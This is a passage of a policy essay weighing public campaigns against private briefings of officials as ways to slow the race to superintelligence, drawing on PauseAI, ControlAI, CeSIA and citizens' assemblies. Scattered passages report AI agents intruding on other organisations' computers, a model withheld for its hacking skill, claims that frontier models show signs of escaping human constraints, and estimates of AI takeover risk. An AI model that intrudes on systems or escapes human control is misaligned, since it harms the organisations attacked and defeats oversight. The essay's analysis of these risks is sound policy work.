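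Governments would still matter, since Washington and Beijing are in a similar game and American companies cite China as their reason for not slowing down. Whether the players see the game as a stag hunt is also a matter of judgement. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes that has payoffs closer to those of a prisoner's dilemma, so assurance alone will not persuade them to slow down.

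Wiblin is confident that the American government could stop the race at home if it made this its top priority. By his account, only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. He thinks a treaty would be fairly easy to reach if China also found the race too dangerous. If it didn't, he would want the United States to try technical briefings, then concessions and threats, and sabotage as a last resort. Sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival's most valued projects could itself start a catastrophe, so this part of his argument is much less secure than the part about factories.

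### Legislators without a constituency

PauseAI's case for a movement, which da Rui and Fournes published in 2026, begins with an imaginary meeting in Brussels, where a policy expert briefs a member of the European Parliament. She is mostly convinced but does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry whose investment her own government wants, and taking a position before her colleagues, who are waiting to see who ends up looking foolish. She tells herself that if the danger were real, her constituents would be writing to her about it. Da Rui and Fournes then imagine the same meeting after six months of steady messages from voters. The expert's argument is no better, but the messages have made it politically safe for the legislator to agree.

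They say they saw this happen at their conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, but they describe it in two ways. In their summary, a sympathetic member said she agreed with them but could not act without public support. Later they name her as Saskia Bricmont and report that she agreed and asked for more public support. Only the first version supports the third premise, because a politician who asks campaigners for more support may be declining politely. At the same event, Brando Benifei, one of the two lead negotiators of the EU's AI Act, suggested moving the Act's code of practice towards restrictions on development beyond certain levels of capability. He had no more public support for this than Bricmont did, although a suggestion commits a politician to much less than a vote does.

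Da Rui and Fournes respond to cases like Benifei's by arguing that a legislator who privately agrees can quietly change course under pressure from industry lobbyists unless a visible movement holds her to her word. The industry's pressure is well funded and concentrated on a few decisions, while public worry is diffuse and puts almost no pressure on anyone until somebody organises it.

Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, thinks the trouble starts earlier, because most people have not heard of the problem. He considers low awareness a major reason for the failure of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and of more ambitious federal and global proposals. "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" he asks. But low awareness did not stop California's legislature from passing the contested bill in 2024, when by the Observatory's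 own measure about 15% of Americans were aware of extinction risk from AI. The governor then vetoed it. Perhaps he would have signed it if more voters had been paying attention, so the episode is still consistent with Barten's explanation.

Existential Risk Observatory's surveys also complicate Barten's argument. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, he reports that people who are aware of the risk often support far-reaching rules such as a government-mandated pause, and that some of the unaware do too. People can want a pause because they fear for their jobs. Barten still doubts that a majority supports rules aimed specifically at preventing extinction. Awareness might therefore affect what a law covers more than whether one passes, and a law written to protect jobs could do very little about loss of control.

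Wiblin thinks the gap is in salience, and that AI risk has to become a country's first priority, or perhaps its second or third, before its government will do anything as drastic as stopping the race. If it did, the public's total influence would be "probably even larger than that of the AI companies". He adds that politicians are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster that somebody had warned them about. That fear could influence them long before AI decides an election, since a minister with two hundred letters of warning on file can imagine the press coverage after a disaster. But officials can be blamed only if people survive to blame them, so the fear gives them a stronger reason to prevent a serious accident than to prevent extinction.

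Hendrix found that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration has rejected a slowdown. Wiblin can reply that these people didn't care enough about the issue to worry politicians. A sceptic can say that the administration was free to ignore them and would be again. These explanations lead to different predictions only once voters rank AI among their top concerns, which hasn't happened yet.

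Holly Elmore made a more modest case in 2023 that withstands most of these doubts. Elmore, who came to AI from animal advocacy and went on to lead PauseAI US, argued that people working on AI safety were using only half of the available tactics, those that work from the inside. She thought public advocacy was worth a great deal of effort even if it worked only occasionally, because the stakes were so high and so few people were doing it. Her argument is that awareness helps, so it doesn't depend on the word "unless" in the third premise.

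Elmore expected pressure from constituents to help legislators resist the industry's lobbyists, so that safety advocates would have to make fewer compromises. She also expected it to help people working inside the system, such as evaluators, who worried at the time that companies would refuse them access to new models. She thought companies under enough public pressure might beg for an evaluation to quiet their critics. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises to evaluators three years later, after months of growing concern inside and outside the industry, so public pressure may have contributed.

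She thought campaigners and the public could say what they wanted a law to achieve and leave legislators and specialists to work out how. Her main demand was that companies prove their systems safe, instead of everyone else having to prove them dangerous. She wanted to begin early because people would be less willing to pause AI once they had come to like it and depend on it. She added that if safety advocates kept quiet, the public would still hear about AI from the industry and from politicians with their own purposes.

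### Knowing that other people know

Several of these campaigners are trying to build common knowledge as well as persuade people. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Millions of people can worry about AI and say nothing because each assumes the others would find the worry strange. ControlAI (2026) describes a large part of its approach as building common knowledge of extinction risk, "so people know that other people know about this risk".

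Suppose ten legislators privately believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. One will say so regardless of what the others do, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the legislator who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead, only the first one speaks. A reporter would then see one eccentric legislator and nine who seem unconcerned, even though all ten hold the same beliefs as in the first case.

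If opinion works like this, a small sign that others are worried can have an enormous effect or none, and it is very hard to predict which. A campaign that seems to have failed might have succeeded if one more person had spoken up.

Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, gives a reason why people wait for others to act first. A fund manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market and keep his clients, but one who loses money alone goes out of business. Managers therefore imitate each other, and Fournes believes politicians do the same. A visible group of worried voters makes it safer for a politician to speak, even if the politician learns nothing new from them.

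Wiblin's advice to talk to friends and colleagues rests on much the same idea, that people learn from those they trust which views are sensible. He thinks such a cascade is already under way. One might also happen between governments, if a medium-sized country declared a national emergency over AI companies' efforts to have AI improve itself and others felt freer to follow. Grace's plan to ring bells across a city at 8pm is almost purely an attempt to create common knowledge, since ringing a bell conveys no argument.

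The mechanism doesn't always need a mass audience. In its early years, the Existential Risk Observatory found that the way to inform a society was to inform the leaders of its public debate, who then informed others. It once held a drinks evening for journalists, prominent thinkers and people working on existential risk, and concluded that "social proof is key". The ten legislators could likewise find each other through a private briefing and a published list of supporters. ControlAI publishes such a list in Britain, with more than 110 parliamentarians.

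Da Rui and Fournes think broadcasting is too weak for the purpose. They cite the sociologist Damon Centola, who found that people take up risky or controversial positions only after repeated contact with several people they trust. They also cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied to join believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew more in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising than in the strength of their convictions. Writing to a legislator is far less dangerous than going to Mississippi was, so friends may matter less for it. Still, the finding suggests that local groups can help committed volunteers act in a way that a video cannot.

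Newspapers have been reporting for some time that most people think AI is moving too fast, so much of this is already common knowledge, yet it hasn't produced much action. People may still lack any sign that others would change their votes over it. A cascade is also no evidence that the belief is true, because people who wait for each other before speaking will spread a false alarm as readily as a real one.

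Wiblin expects the next large shift to come from incidents. A warning shot, meaning a visible AI incident short of catastrophe, could worry millions of people in a week. Da Rui and Fournes believe this concern would fade without result unless a movement already existed to turn it into demands, so they want funding before the event. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. The movement was still small, and the administration continued to oppose a slowdown. Da Rui and Fournes would predict this outcome, but the incidents may have been too minor to move anyone.

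### Industries that specialists govern

Hardly any voters could describe how a government agency decides that a drug or a reactor is safe, but most voters benefit from its work. In May 2023 Altman and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the industry, testified to Congress and agreed that AI needed an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, by Landemore, Sorota and Tang, reports that Marcus also wanted scientists to test new systems before release. If specialists can run such an agency well, an informed public seems unnecessary for the purposes of the third premise.

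One reply is that an agency needs a law before it can act, and Congress has not created this agency. Specialists are good at applying a rule that companies must prove a product safe, but somebody has to impose the rule over the companies' objections. In 1938 the FDA got the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people. Public anger may therefore be necessary only at the start. But the deaths caused that anger, without any earlier campaign to teach Americans about toxicology.

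Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments reached earlier international moratoriums, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They argue that AI is different because companies and governments have so much more to gain by continuing. That is plausible, but it limits the third premise to measures that powerful people would fight hard to prevent. The premise is most convincing for a halt.

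### A say in a risk of death

Elmore also gave a different kind of reason, which was that it felt wrong to her to know of a danger and not warn the people it threatened. Many people hold a stronger version of this view, that anyone who might die from a risk should have a say in whether to take it, even if their say doesn't make the outcome safer.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates two kinds of reason for preferring democratic decisions to decisions by experts. Instrumental reasons are based on democratic decisions turning out better, and non-instrumental reasons are based on people being entitled to them regardless of how they turn out. The five premises are all instrumental, while the claim that people are entitled to a say is non-instrumental.

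Physicists had a version of this dispute long before large language models, over fears that a particle collider might set off a catastrophe. Experts on both sides had to decide how small a chance was small enough. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objected that scientists picked by the facility's managers were deciding this by their own standards, which might not match those of the public or even of risk specialists. An evaluator who tests a model for its maker, against the maker's own thresholds, is in a similar position.

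Cremer and Kemp make this case most fully in *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of their own field. They were researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, in two of the institutes that founded the study of existential risk. They argue that the field's most influential work rests on three unusual beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in humans developing into something beyond human. Under total utilitarianism, the goal is the largest possible sum of wellbeing, including that of people who might or might not come to exist. Strong longtermism is the view that in some situations the best choice is the one with the best effects on the very distant future.

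These beliefs change what counts as a catastrophe. Under the field's original definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, even if people live fairly and sustainably for another billion years. A permanent ban on superintelligence might therefore be a disaster under that definition but a success for someone who values a fair and sustainable life more than technological maturity. Technical experts can't settle which standard is right, and Cremer and Kemp think a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group should not choose for everyone. They write that "choosing which risks to take must be a democratic endeavour." In a 2024 version, they add that the dominant approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

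Cremer and Kemp also offer instrumental reasons. One is a result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of individually better ones. The result is of limited use here because Hong and Page's problem-solvers all agree on what a better answer is, and people who disagree about acceptable risk often don't. Another reason is that citizens will seldom tolerate a plan that might kill a large share of them, and Cremer and Kemp note that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars. They also mention the common complaint that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If the complaint is justified, public caution sometimes blocks useful technologies as well.

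This gives campaigners only partial support. Cremer and Kemp warn that greater fear makes it easier for a government to justify emergency powers, and that fear of extinction could justify almost anything. They want the public to deliberate, which is different from wanting it alarmed. Landemore more bluntly calls "doomism" a terrible way to organise people.

Governments can have the same duty without any public involvement. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases states' obligation to regulate AI on the right to life, which it treats as the core right from which others derive. On this approach, a government must protect its people whether or not they have heard of the danger. People are entitled to protection but not to a vote on the matter, so someone who cares only about the right to life has no special reason to want a public information campaign.

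### Who can consent for everyone

Using a chatbot to plan a holiday is poor evidence that someone accepts a chance of extinction, particularly if nobody has told them about it. Defenders of AI companies sometimes argue that customers have already consented by using the products. That argument also doesn't cover people who have never used a chatbot, who face the same risk.

A more serious objection is that people elect representatives to make decisions about danger on their behalf, such as how many nuclear weapons to keep and which reactors to license. *The Right to AI* (2025) holds that decisions affecting the public should include the people affected, but elections already include them in a sense. Americans elected a president, who heard the case for slowing down and rejected it.

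Defenders of the consent argument can answer that few people voted in 2024 with superintelligence in mind. The same is true of most government decisions, but voters can usually correct a bad one at the next election, and there would be no next election after extinction. Defenders can also point out that about 96% of the people an American company might kill live outside the United States and have no vote in its elections. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* points to the irony that Amodei calls the race one between democracy and autocracy while the companies deploy dangerous systems without the people's consent. The point about foreigners is the hardest to answer, but it is also awkward for campaigners, because even a well-informed American electorate could not consent for the rest of the world.

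An informed public might also accept the risks of AI. Someone whose child has an incurable disease could reasonably accept a small chance of catastrophe for a large chance of a cure. A surgeon seeking a patient's consent has to explain the operation's purpose as well as its risks. A campaign that presents only the danger may be persuasive, but it doesn't obtain consent in that sense, and neither does a company's advertisement that presents only the benefits.

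### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly tries to find out what people would choose after hearing both sides. Organisers pick the members at random so that the group roughly resembles the population. The members listen to specialists, debate for days or weeks, and make recommendations. Cremer and Kemp wanted policies on existential risk to pass through such assemblies, because ordinary citizens "will be the ones who will bear this risk". In June 2023 Landemore and colleagues proposed random selection for governing AI, and pointed to older forms of direct participation such as New England town meetings and Indian village assemblies.

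A citizens' assembly can produce more detailed and considered advice than a poll. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, observes that demand for AI regulation has surged but that polls give only a broad idea of which rules people want and who should make them. Snohomish County, in Washington State, held an assembly on how its own government should use AI. Forty residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They spent over 1,000 hours on the work in total, or about 25 hours each, far longer than people spend answering a poll. But bias and accuracy in county services are easier subjects than extinction, and a county government can carry out the advice itself.

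*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and for what purpose, and to judging afterwards whether officials acted properly. They are too slow and know too little to find out why a system malfunctioned or to handle an emergency, though they could set limits in advance on what officials may do in one. This answers much of the objection about specialists, because an engineer can estimate the probability of an accident while an assembly decides what probability is tolerable.

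Because superintelligence threatens everyone, several proposals call for a worldwide assembly. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting one up, with climate as its first subject. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to put assemblies at the centre of international negotiations. Landemore and Tang hope that an assembly independent of both companies and governments could be the witness that competitors in a stag hunt need. It is far from clear whether Beijing or Washington would believe a randomly chosen group over its own intelligence services.

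Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) sets out a plan for when there is too little time to do this properly. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and would produce a draft statement within months. Groups of people would then debate and correct the draft online. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would accept, change or replace the result.

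Landemore admits that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that the companies would control the models summarising users' answers. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with the World Values Survey and found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries surveyed. She responds that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. But that correction took many decades, and she wants to start with chatbots because there may not be that much time.

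Companies have also consulted the public and then set the results aside. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model was less biased in some respects than the standard one. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new set of principles. A small internal team wrote them with advice from a few outside experts and the company's model, but not from its millions of users.

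If an assembly of a few hundred people can learn about the risk and decide on behalf of everyone else, the rest of the public need not study it, so consent depends less on mass awareness and a video campaign matters less. The rest would still have to accept the decision, which they are unlikely to do if they have never heard of the assembly. Landemore expects a global statement to bind governments only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court would enforce it, and ignoring it would damage a government's reputation only if enough people noticed.

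## The case for working through experts and officials

Voters never see most of the decisions that shape AI policy. An adviser chooses what goes into a minister's briefing, a civil servant words the questions that companies must answer, and an enforcement office decides whether to open a case. People who favour working through experts and officials want to talk to those few people directly. Their strongest claim is that a small number of informed people can secure all the rules that safety requires while most of the public remains unaware of the danger. A weaker claim is that campaigners should approach officials first, because they can reach officials sooner than the public and because no law works without officials.

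### Who would leave the public out

*The Wrong Lever* (2026), an unsigned podcast script from The Right Questions, states the strong version most bluntly. It argues that the race to build advanced AI depends on White House officials, technology executives and regulators, who respond far more to foreign competition, market incentives and the workings of their own institutions than to opinion on TikTok. It concludes that campaigners who try to raise public awareness are talking to the wrong audience. But if geopolitics and profit do drive these people, a private briefing about extinction may not persuade them either.

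Better-known advocates of private work make more modest claims. The journalist Ezra Klein, interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023), thought that regulation depended on lasting relationships with the few people in Washington who write legislation, and that the AI safety community had neglected them. He wanted the law to force AI to be better, and opposed calling for a pause. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends four kinds of work: research on making AI systems do what people intend, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are careful and successful, and information security. Persuading the public is not on the list, but the omission doesn't imply that it is useless.

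Among practitioners, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie comes closest to the strong version in *The invisible side of AI governance*. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank, and about 70% of its work consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. He writes that "the general public has little power", and that in France he would rather talk to the two or three people in the executive who matter than convert the whole parliament. His reasons are partly constitutional. The French president appoints the prime minister, who usually isn't a member of parliament, and most French AI law comes from the European Union. In Britain, where prime ministers come from Parliament and rebellious backbenchers can force a government to act, he thinks briefing legislators makes more sense.

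Governments can take drastic steps without a mass campaign. According to Segerie, the American government reacted to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model by blocking the European release of another model, Claude Fable. But keeping a technology from foreigners is probably much easier for a government politically than stopping its own companies from building it.

Segerie doesn't hold the strong version in full. He partly accepts a colleague's objection that press coverage of AI risk may have helped him gain access to officials. He also concedes that an election can end access to a minister, whereas public pressure is slower but more durable. Leicht, the best-known critic of mass campaigning, defends expert advocacy in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* but believes that existing popular support helped defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. So the strong version has few committed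 defenders. Most people who prefer to work through experts and officials think public opinion matters, but object to spending effort on it now or to organising it at all.

### Officials first

Segerie makes the fullest case for the weaker version in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. His scale of political will runs from level 0, where officials merely know that serious people see a big problem, to level 3, where they push for safety even when it harms their own interests. He reports that his typical meeting with a senior policymaker starts below level 0. A reader, Mass_Driver, suggested eight levels instead, partly to separate officials who agree in private from those who have said so on the record, and Segerie accepted the change.

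Segerie wants to persuade roughly 100 people who set the direction of policy worldwide, plus about 1,000 around them, including aides, cabinet advisers, think-tank staff and leading journalists. People like him cannot reach Donald Trump directly, but Segerie thinks a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers' views. Whether a law is enforced after it passes also depends on these people. Segerie points to the EU's Digital Services Act, a law regulating social media that officials have barely enforced.

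Segerie guesses from his own meetings that most of these 1,000 people have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and others who brief politicians have the same impression. Alfour (2026), who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching legislators, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policymakers and most of the public have not heard of extinction risk, and that think tanks wrongly act as if the difficulty were persuading them. If Alfour is right, advocates can make a lot of progress with little effort, since telling someone about a problem for the first time is easier than changing a settled opinion.

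Segerie draws evidence from a United Nations consultation on AI governance, the Global Dialogue, which received 1,534 written submissions. His team searched them and found that 518 contained the word "cyber", but only 32 discussed biological risks, 15 mentioned "superintelligence", and one mentioned "takeover".

A word search misses submissions that describe the danger in other terms. A reader, cloud, had a language model check every submission for discussion of loss of control or similar risks, and it found 108, or about 7%. One was from MIRI, which had warned of systems that their developers cannot reliably predict or correct. Segerie then rechecked 64 submissions that his own tool had flagged and found that about nine, fewer than 1% of all submissions, explicitly mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. Both counts can be right, because Segerie's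 criterion was narrower.

Neither count measures what officials believe, since the submissions came largely from outside organisations, some of which hide their views. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must never cross. Their text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign it and sent its own. But CeSIA had also taken the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, which Segerie now regards as a mistake. The UN figures may therefore reflect caution more than ignorance, but they still suggest that an official reading the submissions would seldom have seen the argument.

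Officials hear from industry far more often than from civil society or academics. Segerie cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory of the 97 senior-level meetings about AI that the European Commission held in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12, and academics had one.

### How private advice works

When Segerie moved from technical work into policy, he used what he calls the "bazooka", raising his urgent concerns in meetings regardless of what the other person needed. He now thinks this is tolerable with legislators, because there are hundreds of them, but dangerous with the executive, where perhaps three or four people matter and all know each other. He prefers to begin as a "useful assistant", who finds out what the official is working on that month and sends a short note about it, even if it has little to do with extinction. Weeks or months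 later, the official may call with a question closer to the adviser's real concern, and by then the two trust each other.

Some of the results are small but can be verified. CeSIA worked on the questions that AI companies answer about how they manage risks under the Hiroshima AI Process, and made sure the questions covered whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. CeSIA also helped bring about a 40-minute French video on superintelligence that drew five million views, about the most a public video can realistically get in France. Some officials talked about the video, but Segerie says CeSIA's concrete policy successes followed face-to-face conversations.

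Tom, a reader who also works on AI policy in France, doubted that CeSIA had caused several of the outcomes Segerie partly credited to it. Tom's larger complaint was that nothing corrects mistakes in work the public doesn't see. If a think tank handles a briefing badly, no journalist criticises it and no donor finds out, yet the official may stop taking calls from everyone else working on the subject. Wanting to keep an official's trust also gives advisers a reason to avoid unwelcome topics. Segerie accepts that an adviser has to state the real worry at some point or become a sycophant, but under this method the adviser decides when.

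### What political will might be worth

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has tried to estimate how the risk of an AI takeover depends on political will. He ranks scenarios by how seriously people take the danger. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each leading company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt tentatively put the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A.

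Greenblatt has since become less optimistic. In July 2026 he and others published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They present it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Greenblatt estimates that this version of Plan A would cut takeover risk from 45% to about 19%, a reduction of about 58%. He defined the plans a little differently this time, and he thinks the result depends heavily on how well governments carry out the agreement. He estimates that a near-ideal version would roughly halve the remaining 19%.

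These are one forecaster's judgements, and other specialists would start from a much lower figure than 45%. On Greenblatt's revised numbers, a campaign that raised the chance of Plan A over Plan D by one percentage point would lower takeover risk by about a quarter of a point, compared with nearly 0.4 points on his original numbers. That is a large reduction for such a small shift, which supports Segerie's view that political will deserves more effort. But a campaign that achieved the same shift by frightening voters would lower the risk just as much, so these estimates are not a reason to prioritise officials.

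### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians is the best available test of how much private briefings can achieve. In December 2024 it began approaching them with no contacts in Parliament and about three staff assigned to the work. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement. lgonza and a co-author give these figures in an evaluation that compares ControlAI with other British campaigns. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found. They took much of their data from ControlAI, which also had a chance to comment on their draft.

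Dividing the number of signatures by the number of meetings gives 0.78 signatures per meeting. This overstates the effect of the briefings, because some politicians signed by email or before their meeting had started. Among those who were not already supporters, 48.5% signed after being briefed. If that rate applied to all 160 meetings, the briefings would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so would have come some other way.

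ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which the evaluators credit with about 5 to 10 signatures. That is roughly one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, so one meeting produced about as many signatures as 500 to 1,000 emails. By that estimate, the emails account for at most ten of the 47 signatures that did not come from a briefing. Some of the rest presumably came from ControlAI's own messages to politicians, and some politicians may have signed because they saw their colleagues' names on the list.

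The gap nearly disappears when measured in hours of work. Three people working for 16 months put in roughly 7,700 hours, or about 100 hours for each of the 78 signatures. If each email took its sender five minutes, the emails behind one signature took between 83 and 167 hours. The five minutes is a guess, and the estimate leaves out the work of building the mailing list. But volunteers send the emails unpaid, so a group that could not afford more advisers might still do well to ask its supporters to write.

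The effects of briefings and emails from the public are also hard to separate. An MP who has received a dozen emails about superintelligence may accept a briefing she would otherwise have declined, and ControlAI would then attribute her signature to the meeting. The emails cannot explain most of the recruitment, since subscribers sent most of them from the second half of 2025 onwards, but they may have made later meetings easier to get. ControlAI could find out by asking subscribers in randomly chosen constituencies to email their MPs before it requests meetings, then comparing how often MPs there and elsewhere agree to meet.

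Nearly half of the 93 signers at Westminster sit in the House of Lords, whose members never face an election. These peers are the clearest evidence that politicians will sign without pressure from voters. For the same reason, their signatures provide little evidence about whether an MP with a marginal seat would defy a party leader over AI.

A signature commits a politician to less than a vote does, and this statement was fairly easy to sign. It describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, but its only request is that Britain deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Members of the governing party could sign it by asking their government to keep its word. Segerie, who praises ControlAI's work, expects one half-hour meeting with a senior official to achieve almost nothing, because people change their minds only after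 hearing the same message repeatedly from independent sources. Yet half of ControlAI's listeners signed after one briefing. Perhaps many of them had no opinion to change and agreed to a reasonable-sounding text without becoming convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone.

Supporters have other reasons for signing. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the parliamentary campaign, told Ahmed for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) that success for her meant both serious investment in British AI and official recognition of the threat from superintelligence. Someone who mainly wanted the investment could sincerely support the campaign.

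Some signers have gone further. The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. The Commons had not considered the amendment when the evaluators wrote. Two debates and a proposed amendment are more than most new causes get in 16 months, but they have not yet changed what AI companies are allowed to do.

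The evaluators chose eight other campaigns for comparison. Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 supporters a year, compared with about 94 for ControlAI. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in 2005, is a more awkward comparison. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and the bill that became the Climate Change Act of 2008 appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the launch. The Big Ask had an easier task, because signing a motion is easy for an MP and the public already knew about climate change. Still, it relied mainly on mass letter-writing and won a binding national law.

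ControlAI mostly met backbench MPs and peers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The department responsible for AI held nearly nine meetings with industry for every one with anyone else. Segerie would see ControlAI's limited contact with ministers as the real gap, because he thinks people with power generally cannot sign statements, so a list of signers tends to leave them out.

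The method has worked elsewhere, at least in its early stages. One employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and the Canadian Parliament then held hearings on superintelligence at which Tegmark and others testified. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that the organization had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries by March. But ControlAI doesn't claim that briefings are enough, and its plan for national bans and treaties calls for "informed governments backed by public demand for action".

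### Beijing, Paris and the United Nations

One would expect elite opinion to matter most in China, because its leaders face no competitive elections. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The argument therefore reached an official Chinese journal without a mass campaign like those in the West. It is much less clear how it got there. Chinese scientists may have made the case, or the essay's writers may have drawn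 their own conclusions from a year of AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers. The essay also does not oblige any Chinese company to slow down.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company could probably carry on as before without breaking the agreement.

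Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He has no power to make countries meet that deadline.

All three steps came through official channels, and in 2016 it might have seemed eccentric to predict that a party journal in Beijing would publish a warning about human survival. But none of them penalizes a company that ignores it. Plan A depends on an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, which they reach by 2029 in the *AI 2040* scenario, and neither government signed even the Paris Call. The public was also paying a good deal of attention to AI by the autumn of 2026, so these steps can't be credited entirely to private persuasion.

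### Officials who believe and do nothing

An official can believe a briefing and still have no reason to act on it. Leicht argues that plenty of information about AI risk is already available, and that safety advocates now need to make politicians prioritize it but have too few ways to do this. Vice President Vance has read *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The administration later rejected a slowdown. Vance may not have believed the forecast, but it is hard to argue that the White House was unaware of the warning.

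Segerie's own count for Congress is consistent with Leicht's complaint, since only about three of the 40 members who had discussed the subject publicly had reached his top level. A former corporate lobbyist who replied to his essay argued that American politicians want both money and votes, and that safety advocates need the votes because the industry will always have more money. The lobbyist thought politicians would be very hard to persuade if neither their donors nor their voters wanted what the advocates wanted.

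Segerie answers that the public's wishes don't reach policy very well either, since the White House has mostly ignored the polls. He thinks the biggest advances came from individual legislators who cared a great deal, such as Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, and Alex Bores, who did the same in New York. Senator Josh Hawley co-sponsored a bill to require testing of advanced systems for loss of control, while his own party's administration opposed this kind of regulation. They show that conviction can be enough to make a politician act. But Wiener and Bores also needed majorities, and conviction alone doesn't explain why colleagues who probably cared much less voted for their bills.

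Advocates can also give officials a reason other than AI risk to adopt the same policies. Whittlestone suggests policies that reduce AI risk and also serve goals a government already has. A testing institute can help ministers track new technology, and a plan for AI emergencies would be useful in an ordinary cyberattack. She insists that the second benefit must be genuine, because advocates who invent one will lose their integrity. This approach suits modest measures well, but it is much harder to find an existing government goal that a halt to frontier AI would serve, unless the government already regards superintelligence as a danger to the country.

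Andrea's answer is to make governments see superintelligence as a threat to national security. Governments make large sacrifices to deal with such threats, often without waiting for voters to make them a top priority. A president who believed that superintelligence was as dangerous as nuclear war would have a far stronger reason to act than a few thousand votes. This is the best reply to Leicht, but it requires much deeper conviction than most briefings seem to produce. Segerie found this out after Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. In the ministerial offices he visited, officials took cyberattacks more seriously, but their concern went no further, and some asked whether it was all hype. He spent those meetings explaining that Anthropic was good at marketing but that the underlying trend was real.

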